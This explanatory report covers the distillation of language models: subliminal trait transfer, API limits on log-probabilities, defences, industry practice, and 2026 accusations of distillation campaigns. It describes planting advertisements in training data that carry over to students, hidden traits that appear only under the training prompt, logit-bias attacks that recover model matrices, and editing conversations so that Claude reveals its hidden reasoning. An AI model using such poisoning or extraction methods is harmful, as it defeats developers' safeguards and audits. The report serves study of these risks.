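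A simple classifier that tried to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from control lists had an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance. The signal seems to be concentrated at a few positions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token is with and without a biasing prompt, and finds that five tokens per sequence account for about 70% of the total difference. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler and He (2026) trained a student on ordinary prose that faithfully paraphrased other text, and its preference for an animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the original text expressed dislike of the animal.

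Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect depends on the LoRA adapters that most of these experiments train. In their tests, it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank sets the number of added weights) and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), attributed the peak at intermediate ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the smallest adapters learned the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student all of whose weights were trained. With 500,000 lists, the second student also acquired a strong preference.

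LoRA therefore isn't necessary, and collecting more text makes the effect stronger. Nief and colleagues also found that whether the trait appears can depend on the prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt it had seen in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it. The model's original rate was 8.9%. A test of a copy could easily miss the trait if it used a different prompt from the one in training.

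### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a starting model, and gave a mathematical reason. In a simplified version, suppose the two begin with the same weights, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so a small step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

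Stanton and colleagues' results with image classifiers seem to contradict this. Student and teacher agreed 77% of the time whether or not the student started from the teacher's initial weights. But the teacher had moved a long way from those weights during training. In subliminal learning, the teacher is usually the student's own starting model with an added prompt or light fine-tuning. That is closer to the experiment in which the student began near the teacher's final weights and matched the teacher almost perfectly.

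Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and counted the training runs in which a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
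| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually small, and the strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. A company distilling its own model may well start the student from a close relative of the teacher, but an outside copier usually can't, so its student should pick up much less from unrelated text.

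Tang and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's next-token probabilities for text the students wrote themselves. The preference transferred more consistently and with less training than it did through sampled text. It transferred in 26 of 30 pairs where the teacher and student were different models, and pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. The two sets of experiments used different text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

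The preference was also much less hidden here. The researchers had removed passages that mentioned the animal, but this didn't filter the probabilities that accompanied the remaining text, and the teacher still gave unusually high probabilities to words related to the animal. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained in one direction between two Pythia models of different sizes.

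### An advertising bias through text and through logits

Distilling from probabilities rather than sampled text may make little difference for a bias that is visible in the text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted advertisements for a fictitious company, Gibble, in the training data of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, then distilled it into a 2-billion-parameter student. In one version, 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples were reviews whose summaries contained an advertisement. Advertisements for Gibble then appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's review summaries and 76.9% of the student's, but in neither model's output on other tasks.

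In another version, 50 poisoned examples covered many tasks. This table compares a student trained on the teacher's text with one trained on the teacher's 128 largest probabilities at each position. The teacher's figures are averages over three runs.

| Tasks | Teacher | Student, from text | Student, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in distillation | 69.2% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| Not used in distillation | 5.6% | 36.6% | 32.8% |

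When the bias affected only review summaries, the student trained on probabilities advertised 4.2 percentage points more often than the one trained on text. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that training on probabilities probably transfers the bias more effectively. However, the student trained on text advertised more often on unseen tasks, and all the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 4 to 7 points for students trained on text. It is safer to conclude that both methods transfer the bias about equally well.

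Neither student is a faithful copy, since both advertise about six times as often as the teacher on unseen tasks. This is probably because the distillation data came from ten tasks in which the teacher usually advertised. Those data didn't show that the teacher seldom advertises on other tasks, and neither did the teacher's probabilities for the same answers. Prompts from a wider range of tasks would probably have improved fidelity more than either kind of label.

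### Calibration, variety and rare text

Few experiments have directly measured calibration or variety in language models trained only on a teacher's text. In theory, a student with enough data and capacity should inherit the teacher's calibration and variety from text sampled at temperature 1, but not from greedy or low-temperature text. Stanton and colleagues found that the most faithful student in a group of image classifiers was always the best calibrated, but those students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities. Nagarajan and colleagues found exaggerated confidence in students that also had the probabilities, so having them doesn't guarantee calibration.

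A copier can check both properties with text alone, at least for short answers. If the teacher gives "Sports" a probability of 1.39% for the tennis headline, 1,000 samples at temperature 1 should contain that answer about 14 times, give or take 4. That is precise enough to detect a student model that gives it 40%, or even 4%. For longer answers, the copier can compare how many different plots or business ideas each model produces in 100 attempts.

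Samples can therefore teach and test how a model usually behaves, including its common mistakes and some preferences that no reader would notice. They are of little use for behaviour that almost never appears. Suppose a teacher and one student each give a dangerous answer a probability of one in ten thousand, while another student gives it one in a billion. A hundred samples from each student would probably not include that answer, so they wouldn't show which student is closer to the teacher. A copier who can obtain the teacher's probability for the answer can tell by comparing it with each student's.

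## What commercial APIs return, and the cost of recovering the rest

Customers of OpenAI's GPT-3 API could once look up the probability that the model gave to any text. The "echo" setting made the API repeat the supplied text in its response. If the customer also requested log-probabilities, the API returned one for each token of that text, so a single call could score a whole page. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped accepting the two settings together in 2023, so customers could then get log-probabilities only for text the model had generated.

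OpenAI's later chat models returned up to 20 log-probabilities at each position of their own output. A developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirms that this worked for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025. But OpenAI's reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer, have mostly returned none. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says this began with the first reasoning model, o1-preview. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that GPT-5-series models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

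Some of these models let the caller turn reasoning off. A developer who did this with GPT-5.1 got log-probabilities, according to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, except when the request also forced the answer into a fixed data format. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let callers turn it off, so they presumably still return log-probabilities, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the settings altogether.

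### Google and Anthropic

Google offered log-probabilities later and withdrew them faster. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer hit a daily limit on them after three calls. In July 2025, Google made them an official feature of Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, with up to 20 alternatives per position (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).

In 2026, developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests to the Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews had stopped working from one day to the next. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, someone replied that it was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The forum doesn't show whether that person works for Google, but the reply is consistent with Google's removal of the log-probabilities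 section from its *Content generation parameters* documentation between December 2025 and July 2026.

It is less certain whether Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities. In its migration guide, Google tells developers to remove several settings from their requests, but doesn't mention log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though another developer had reported losing them there too. In September 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models to customers already using them.

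Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log-probabilities among the settings this interface ignores, and the response field for them is always empty.

Anthropic used to offer a feature called prefill that partly made up for this. Developers could write the beginning of Claude's answer and have the model continue from there, as described in Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. This let a copier choose the prefix. Models from Claude 4.6 onwards don't support prefill, according to release notes from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that a prefilled answer now produces an error.

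| | GPT-6.2 | Gemini 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Unsupported | Withdrawn for Gemini 3; the Gemini 4 guide doesn't mention them | None |
| Continuing a partial answer | No such feature in the guide | Removed | Returns an error |
| Choice of temperature | Unsupported | Removed | Fixed at 1 |

None of the three companies documents a way to have its newest models continue an answer that the caller has begun, though anyone who runs an open-weight model can still do this.

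OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. In 2025, 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that researchers could reach returned log-probabilities. That figure counts every endpoint equally, regardless of how capable its model is, so it is weak evidence of whether log-probabilities are available for the models worth distilling.

### What the companies say about their reasons

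The companies have seldom cited distillation as the reason for these changes, though it is an obvious motive. OpenAI's guides list log-probabilities as unsupported but don't explain why. Google's guide says of temperature and related settings that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". When LossFunctionary asked in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* why Google's newer interface had no log-probabilities, the reply was that the interface had been streamlined to return a single best answer.

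Anthropic has named distillation as its reason for a different restriction, on editing the earlier parts of a conversation. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back with the next message so that the model can continue its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people running distillation campaigns had been editing the earlier conversation to get Claude to print the hidden reasoning. The API now checks that the conversation before a thinking block is unchanged. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For several slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

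On some of these models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked account, which makes it harder to carry on from a new account after a ban. None of this explains why Anthropic removed prefill or returns no log-probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 also discards its stored reasoning when a caller edits earlier parts of the conversation, and OpenAI gives no reason in its guide.

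### What each change takes away from a copier

Each restriction moves the copier down the ladder of access and rules out particular kinds of distillation.

| Change | New level of access | What the copier loses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops scoring supplied text | Top-k probabilities along the model's own output | Grading a student's whole answer in one call, for on-policy distillation |
| Reasoning models return no log-probabilities | Text | Word-level distillation, even with a truncated distribution |
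| Claude and Gemini reject partial answers | Text from a prompt only | Hard labels for the student's own prefixes, and repeated samples at a chosen position |
| Companies fix the temperature | Text from a prompt only | Greedy output, and high temperatures that make rare tokens common enough to count |

The last change blocks the method Golowich and colleagues found for recovering logits by sampling at very high temperatures. It also stops a copier from checking a student's top token against the teacher's greedy output.

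A fixed temperature of 1 is convenient for the copier because it is the right setting for learning the teacher's real probabilities from text. But Anthropic also fixes a setting called top-p at 0.99, so Claude's output isn't quite an unrestricted sample. At each step, the software considers only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of about 99%. A developer in the GPT-5.2 thread reports a similar fixed value of 0.98 for OpenAI's models.

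If the dropped tokens had 1% of the probability at every position, an unrestricted sample of 500 tokens would contain at least one of them 99.3% of the time. Someone copying Claude never sees these tokens where the software drops them, however many samples they buy. Ordinary customers don't see them either, so a copy of the product doesn't need them, but they matter to anyone studying how the underlying model behaves in the tail of its distribution.

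A copier without prefill can still paste a half-finished answer into the prompt and ask the model to continue it. But the pasted text is then part of a user's request, and the next-token distribution can be very different from what it would be in the middle of the model's own answer.

The remaining methods need only complete answers. They are ordinary sequence-level distillation, a discriminator trained on the teacher's text, and rubrics or marks that the teacher writes on request, which worked well in Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

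### When the reasoning is hidden

Hidden reasoning changes what a probability means. Before a reasoning model writes its answer a to a prompt x, it writes a chain of reasoning c, and different runs produce different chains. The probability of the answer is therefore a sum over every chain the model might have written:

p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

If an API reported a log-probability with the answer, it would be the logarithm of p(a | x, c) for the one chain the model happened to write. Suppose a model sorts an ambiguous headline, and its reasoning favours "Art" in 70% of runs and "Sports" in 30%. After reasoning, the model gives 99% to the favoured category and 1% to the other. The true probability of "Art" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but the reported log-probability would nearly always correspond to 99%, sometimes for "Art" and sometimes for "Sports".

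The copier could average the reported probabilities over many runs. The average converges to the right value, but hardly faster than counting the answers does. The variance per run is 0.212 for counting and 0.202 for averaging, about 5% less. Almost all of the variance comes from which chain of reasoning the model writes, and knowing the final word's probability doesn't reduce that part. For short answers like this one, a company that hides the reasoning gives away little more by publishing the answer's log-probabilities.

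Long answers are different because the model still has many choices of wording after it finishes reasoning, and top-k probabilities along the answer would show those choices. On average, they would even be correct targets for a student that never sees the reasoning, because the reasoning chains that lead to a given opening of the answer occur in the right proportions. Word-level distillation could use these probabilities, so OpenAI withholds something useful by refusing to return them.

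Scoring a chosen text is harder. Even if the old echo setting worked on a reasoning model, adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens would give the answer's log-probability after only one chain of reasoning. Its overall probability is a weighted average over all possible chains, which nobody can list. A copier could estimate it from a sample of chains, but most of the total might come from a few rare chains that make that exact wording likely, and the sample would probably miss them. Someone with the model's weights has the same difficulty, though they can at least read the chains and draw as many as their computing budget allows.

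The copier also cannot train the student on the teacher's reasoning, which is where the teacher's probabilities helped most in Ghita and colleagues' comparison. Anthropic's API can return a summary of Claude's thinking, but a student trained on summaries learns to write summaries that omit many of the working steps.

### The cost of estimating a probability from samples

A copier with text alone can estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting. Dividing the standard deviation of the observed frequency, √(p(1 − p)/n) after n draws, by p gives the relative error e, and solving for n gives

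n ≈ (1 − p) / (p·e²)

The costs below are for a typical error of 10% (e = 0.1). They are based on Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens and an assumed 1,000 tokens per draw, most of them hidden reasoning.

| Probability of the answer | Draws needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | $4 |
| 0.1 | 900 | $36 |
| 0.0139 ("Sports" in the tennis example) | 7,100 | $284 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | $396 |
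| One in a million | 100 million | $4 million |

Halving the error quadruples the cost. The copier also has to request each draw separately, because Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface returns only one answer per request and Google has removed the option of several answers in Gemini 4.

Errors accumulate over longer texts. Suppose an API accepts any prefix, and a copier wants the probability of a 200-token answer in which each token has a probability of one half. With 100 draws per token, each token's estimate has a relative error of about 10%. Together these produce an error of about 1.4 in the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, so the estimate is typically off by a factor of four. Estimating the whole answer's probability to within 10% takes about 20,000 draws per token, or 4 million in all. GPT-3's echo setting made the exact probability available in one call.

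Training on samples is still practical, because sequence-level distillation never needs an accurate probability for any one text. The extra work falls on anyone who needs to answer a specific question, such as how often a model gives a particular piece of dangerous advice.

### Recovering hidden probabilities with token biases

Until 2024, callers could recover the missing probabilities much more precisely by using logit biases. Many APIs let callers add a number to any token's logit, to ban a word or make it more common. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) and separate work by Carlini and colleagues showed that these biases could reveal the full next-token distribution through an API that reported only the top few log-probabilities.

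Under the softmax, adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by eᵇ. A token with a probability of one in a million is far too rare to appear among the top five, but a bias of 14 raises its probability to about 55%, so the API reports it. Since the caller knows the bias, they can calculate the original probability from the reported one.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one complete distribution takes about 20,000 calls if the API reports five log-probabilities per call. If it reports none, the caller has to infer the distribution from which token the model picks under different biases, which takes about 800,000 calls, or eight per vocabulary token.

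These methods were never a realistic way to collect training data. At 20,000 calls per position, recovering the distributions for a single 200-token answer would take 4 million calls, while an API that returns top-20 log-probabilities gives most of the useful information in one call.

The bigger worry was that complete distributions reveal details of the model itself. A language model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector, a few thousand numbers long, by a large fixed matrix. Its 100,000 logits therefore vary in only a few thousand independent ways, and a caller with enough complete distributions can count these to find the vector's length. Finlayson and colleagues used this method to estimate that the internal vector of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 4,096 entries. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates,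 for less than $20. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's matrix would cost under $2,000.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. At OpenAI, a bias could still change which token the model picked, but it no longer changed the log-probabilities that the API reported. This blocked the cheaper method while still letting customers use both biases and log-probabilities. The slower method needs only a working bias setting, so it does not work through Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface, which ignores that setting.

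### What other customers lose

Most people request log-probabilities for reasons other than copying a model. In a guide for Google, Dong suggests using them for classification. In one example, a model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of 97.9% for "Neutral", 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative". A business can accept labels above 90% automatically and send the rest to a person. Dong also suggests using log-probabilities to offer likely next words as someone types, and to check whether the documents a model was given support its answer.

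The forum threads show that developers had come to rely on this. The person who started the thread about GPT-5 models had lost a way of scoring confidence and asked what else would work. One substitute is to repeat the question and count how often the model gives the same answer. If the true rate is 90%, 100 repetitions will typically measure it to within three percentage points, but they multiply the price by 100, and the check used to come free with the answer. Asking the model to state its confidence takes one call, but the number it gives may have little to do with how often it is right.

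Part of this information would be lost even if the API returned log-probabilities for reasoning models. The reasoning usually determines the label before the model writes it, so the label's log-probability would be close to zero for easy and difficult cases alike. OpenAI's models with reasoning switched off suit this work better, and they seem to be the ones that still return log-probabilities.

The loss of prefill and temperature also affects other users. In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a developer lists uses including continuing a story from an exact point, passing one agent's conclusions to another as its starting text, and running experiments that other researchers can reproduce. Google suggests replacing the controls with written instructions and a feature that forces answers into a fixed format. These cover some of the uses, but not continuing a text from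 an exact point. Claude models from 4.7 onwards also reject any temperature below 1, according to Anthropic's documentation, which contradicts the developer's claim that Google is the only major company to have removed these controls.

Withholding full distributions also makes outside auditing harder. Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers can use these distributions to detect when a company has changed the model behind an API. With text alone, detecting a small change in behaviour can take thousands of samples.

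Restricting the probabilities an API returns hurts copiers less than it first appears to, because the methods that use only text work well. Much of the harm falls on people who wanted a confidence score. Losing GPT-3's echo setting hurt copiers more, because it made on-policy distillation from someone else's model cheap, and no combination of the remaining features comes close to replacing it.

### Altering the output so that it teaches less

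A company could also alter the outputs it returns so that a student learns less from them. The mildest version is to round the log-probabilities. Rounding them to one decimal place changes "Art" in the tennis example from 97.23% to 100%, and "Sports" from 1.39% to 1.36%. This would hardly affect the student, but a customer could no longer distinguish 97% from 99.9%.

Ramesh and colleagues' experiment suggests that moderate random noise would do little better. Errors that point in different directions largely cancel over many positions, so only systematic errors can do lasting harm.

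Ma, Chen and colleagues tested corrupted probabilities as a defense for image classifiers in *Undistillable* (2021). They trained a "nasty teacher" to keep its top answers correct while giving misleading probabilities to the wrong ones, and students that learned from those probabilities did worse. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues then showed in *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) that a modified training method could recover much of the lost benefit. A copier can also ignore the probabilities and train on the top answers, so corrupting the probabilities can't protect a model any better than withholding them does. Corrupted probabilities would also mislead every customer who used them as a measure of confidence.

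*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a reasoning model picks its tokens to make its text less useful for distillation. At each step, the method uses a small model in place of the student to estimate how much training on each possible token would harm the student's performance, then makes the more harmful tokens more likely to be chosen. In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered reasoning did worse than students trained on ordinary reasoning from an equally accurate teacher. Stronger alterations also made the teacher less accurate.

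Any such method is limited, because a student with enough data and capacity learns to produce the same altered text it trains on. If that text is good enough for customers to pay for, the student's output will be too. The defence therefore has to rely on ways real students fall short of this ideal, such as their size or the direction of their first training steps. A copier who knows about the defence can choose a different student or rewrite the text before training.

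Altering a model's reasoning is more promising than altering its answers, because many customers never read the reasoning and won't mind if it is strange. But a company whose customers don't read the reasoning can hide it, as Anthropic does, without making its model less accurate. Altering the reasoning also doesn't stop a copier from asking the teacher whether a student's answers are correct. The company can't corrupt those replies without also misgrading the work of customers who use the model to check their own answers.

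## What developers do with their own models and with rivals' models

A company that distils its own model can use the model's probabilities, its text or both, so its choice is evidence of what works in practice. Judging by companies' technical reports, the choice depends on the stage of training. Google has used probabilities in pretraining, the first and longest stage. In later stages, developers tend to start with text and finish with probabilities.

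### Pretraining on the teacher's probabilities

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. Google used the teacher's next-token distribution as the training target for small models in its Gemma family, as *Gemma 2* (2024) explains. It used a less resource-intensive version for models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, described in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). At each position, Google sampled 256 tokens from the teacher's distribution, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. It then set the target probability of every other token to zero and rescaled the sampled tokens' probabilities to sum to one.

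Google's method differs slightly from Anshumann and colleagues' method, which sets each token's target by how often it was drawn. Google's short description suggests that it uses the teacher's own probabilities for the sampled tokens. If so, very rare tokens get too little weight, while likely tokens are almost unaffected. With 256 independent draws per position, a token with a probability of 0.0001 appears at about 2.5% of positions. Its target is about 0.0001 at those positions and zero elsewhere, so its average target is about 40 times too low.

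Google had good reason to use probabilities at this stage, because a teacher can process every position of an existing passage at once but has to write new text one token at a time. The largest Gemma 3 model trained on 14 trillion tokens, and having the teacher write them all would have taken far more computing time and replaced many people's writing with one model's.

Google also distilled Gemma 3 from a larger teacher after pretraining, alongside reinforcement learning. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the newer models' pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from an added reasoning mode.

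### Text first, then probabilities

Alibaba used both kinds of distillation on its smaller Qwen3 models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it first trained six models, with 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, on answers that larger Qwen3 models wrote with and without step-by-step reasoning. This taught the smaller models basic reasoning and how to switch between the two modes. The smaller models then wrote their own answers, and Alibaba trained them to match a larger model's logits on that text, which is called on-policy distillation. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two steps for models that also process images.

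On-policy distillation needs a student that can already write passable answers, so developers have to train the student on the teacher's text first. That text also contains reasoning the student would never have produced by itself.

Alibaba compared the second step with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter student and using only mathematics and programming problems:

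| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every benchmark and took a tenth of the GPU-hours, though that count presumably leaves out training the teacher. Alibaba also argues that the teacher's logits widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and stayed the same with reinforcement learning. But each year's contest has only 30 problems, so the gain was one problem, as it was on AIME 2025.

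The comparison doesn't show that training on probabilities works better than training on text. To test that, Alibaba would have needed to train a third student on the teacher's text for another 1,800 GPU-hours.

### DeepSeek's students, trained on text alone

DeepSeek owned the teacher it distilled in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but it trained the students only on text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, reports about 800,000 training samples. About 600,000 contained reasoning, and the rest covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks. The students were existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

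Those models have different tokenizers from R1's, so DeepSeek could not directly compare their next-token distributions with R1's, but it could still train them on R1's text. Using text also let DeepSeek discard bad answers before training, and anyone can use the same text to train another student later.

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Like Alibaba's experiment, this one shows that a strong teacher helps a small model more than reinforcement learning does, but it doesn't compare distillation from sampled text with distillation from probabilities.

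Alibaba tested DeepSeek's student models on a wider range of tasks. The table's second column gives their scores on AIME 2024 problems translated into 55 languages, and the third gives their scores on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding open-ended requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | In 55 languages | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 12.4 | 4.5 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 13.2 | 17.6 |
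| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 44.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 29.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 73.5 | 92.3 |

The 32-billion-parameter student got 91% of its teacher's score on the original problems, but only 61% on the translated ones and 66% on open-ended requests. The first result alone would make it seem a much closer copy than it was. The training samples probably included little mathematics in most of the languages of the translated problems, though the students' size and earlier training must also matter. The teacher's next-token probabilities for the same samples might not have helped much, since they too would have covered few of the missing languages.

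Comparing these students with Qwen3's doesn't show how much training on probabilities contributed, because the starting models, teachers and training problems all differed. After training on text, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, close to the Llama student's 50.4%, and training on probabilities then raised its score to 74.4%. But DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student reached 69.7% with text alone.

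### Combining specialists in 2026

Xiaomi and DeepSeek have since used on-policy distillation to combine several models' skills in one model, rather than to make a model smaller. Training a model to write better code can make it worse at other tasks, which Xiaomi calls a "see-saw" effect. A developer can avoid this by training a separate specialist for each skill and then distilling them all into one student.

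*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi did this with a 309-billion-parameter model:

1. The model trained on millions of examples, with answers written by Xiaomi's own specialised models.
2. Reinforcement learning produced separate teachers for skills such as mathematics, programming and web search.
3. The student wrote answers, and the teacher for that subject graded each token by the difference between its log-probability and the student's.

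Xiaomi therefore also used text first and probabilities last. These are some of the results of the third step:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

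The student beat the best available teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On creative writing, the best teacher was the student before this step, and training made it worse. Xiaomi also added rewards for correct final answers by default, so some of the improvement may have come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replacing a whole stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. It compares the teacher's and student's full next-token distributions at every position. DeepSeek rejected the single-number grading that Xiaomi uses, saying that the estimates are noisy and often make training unstable.

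Full distributions from ten or more teachers would be too large to store, even on disk. DeepSeek instead stores each teacher's final internal vector, which has far fewer entries than the vocabulary. When the student needs the logits, DeepSeek recovers them by multiplying the vector by the teacher's output matrix. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so a processor only has to hold one output matrix in memory at a time. Developers outside the company could not do this through an ordinary API.

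The DeepSeek report describes the method without giving measurements of how much the full distributions helped. Xiaomi got good results without them, so they may not be essential. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* lists two more models that combine specialists in a similar way, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

The reports together suggest a division of labour:

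| Stage | What the student learns from | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Gemma) | Teacher's probabilities for existing text | The text is already there, and the teacher only has to read it |
| Early post-training (Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-R1's students) | Teacher's text | The student has to see behaviour that it can't yet produce |
| Late post-training (Qwen3, MiMo, DeepSeek-V4) | Teacher's probabilities for the student's text | The student needs corrections to its own mistakes |

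This is evidence that developers think probabilities are worth a good deal of engineering when they can get them. It is weaker evidence that training on text would have worked less well, because companies seldom publish the methods they abandoned and rarely give two methods equal budgets. When they switch from text to probabilities, they usually change the source of the text too, and that change may account for much of the benefit.

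### The accusations of 2026

People who copy a rival's model have less choice of method. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to a Bloomberg report on the memo in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had found "new, obfuscated methods" for getting around its defences. Just Security reports that OpenAI attributed those methods to DeepSeek employees.

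Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it extended its accusations to seven companies, including Xiaomi. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, gives a figure for Alibaba.

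| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading by rubric, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

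Google has made similar accusations. In written testimony to the same House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood cited a report by Google's threat intelligence group and said that xAI had complained too.

The US government then made the broadest claim. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six named companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

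Direct replies from the companies are hard to find. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

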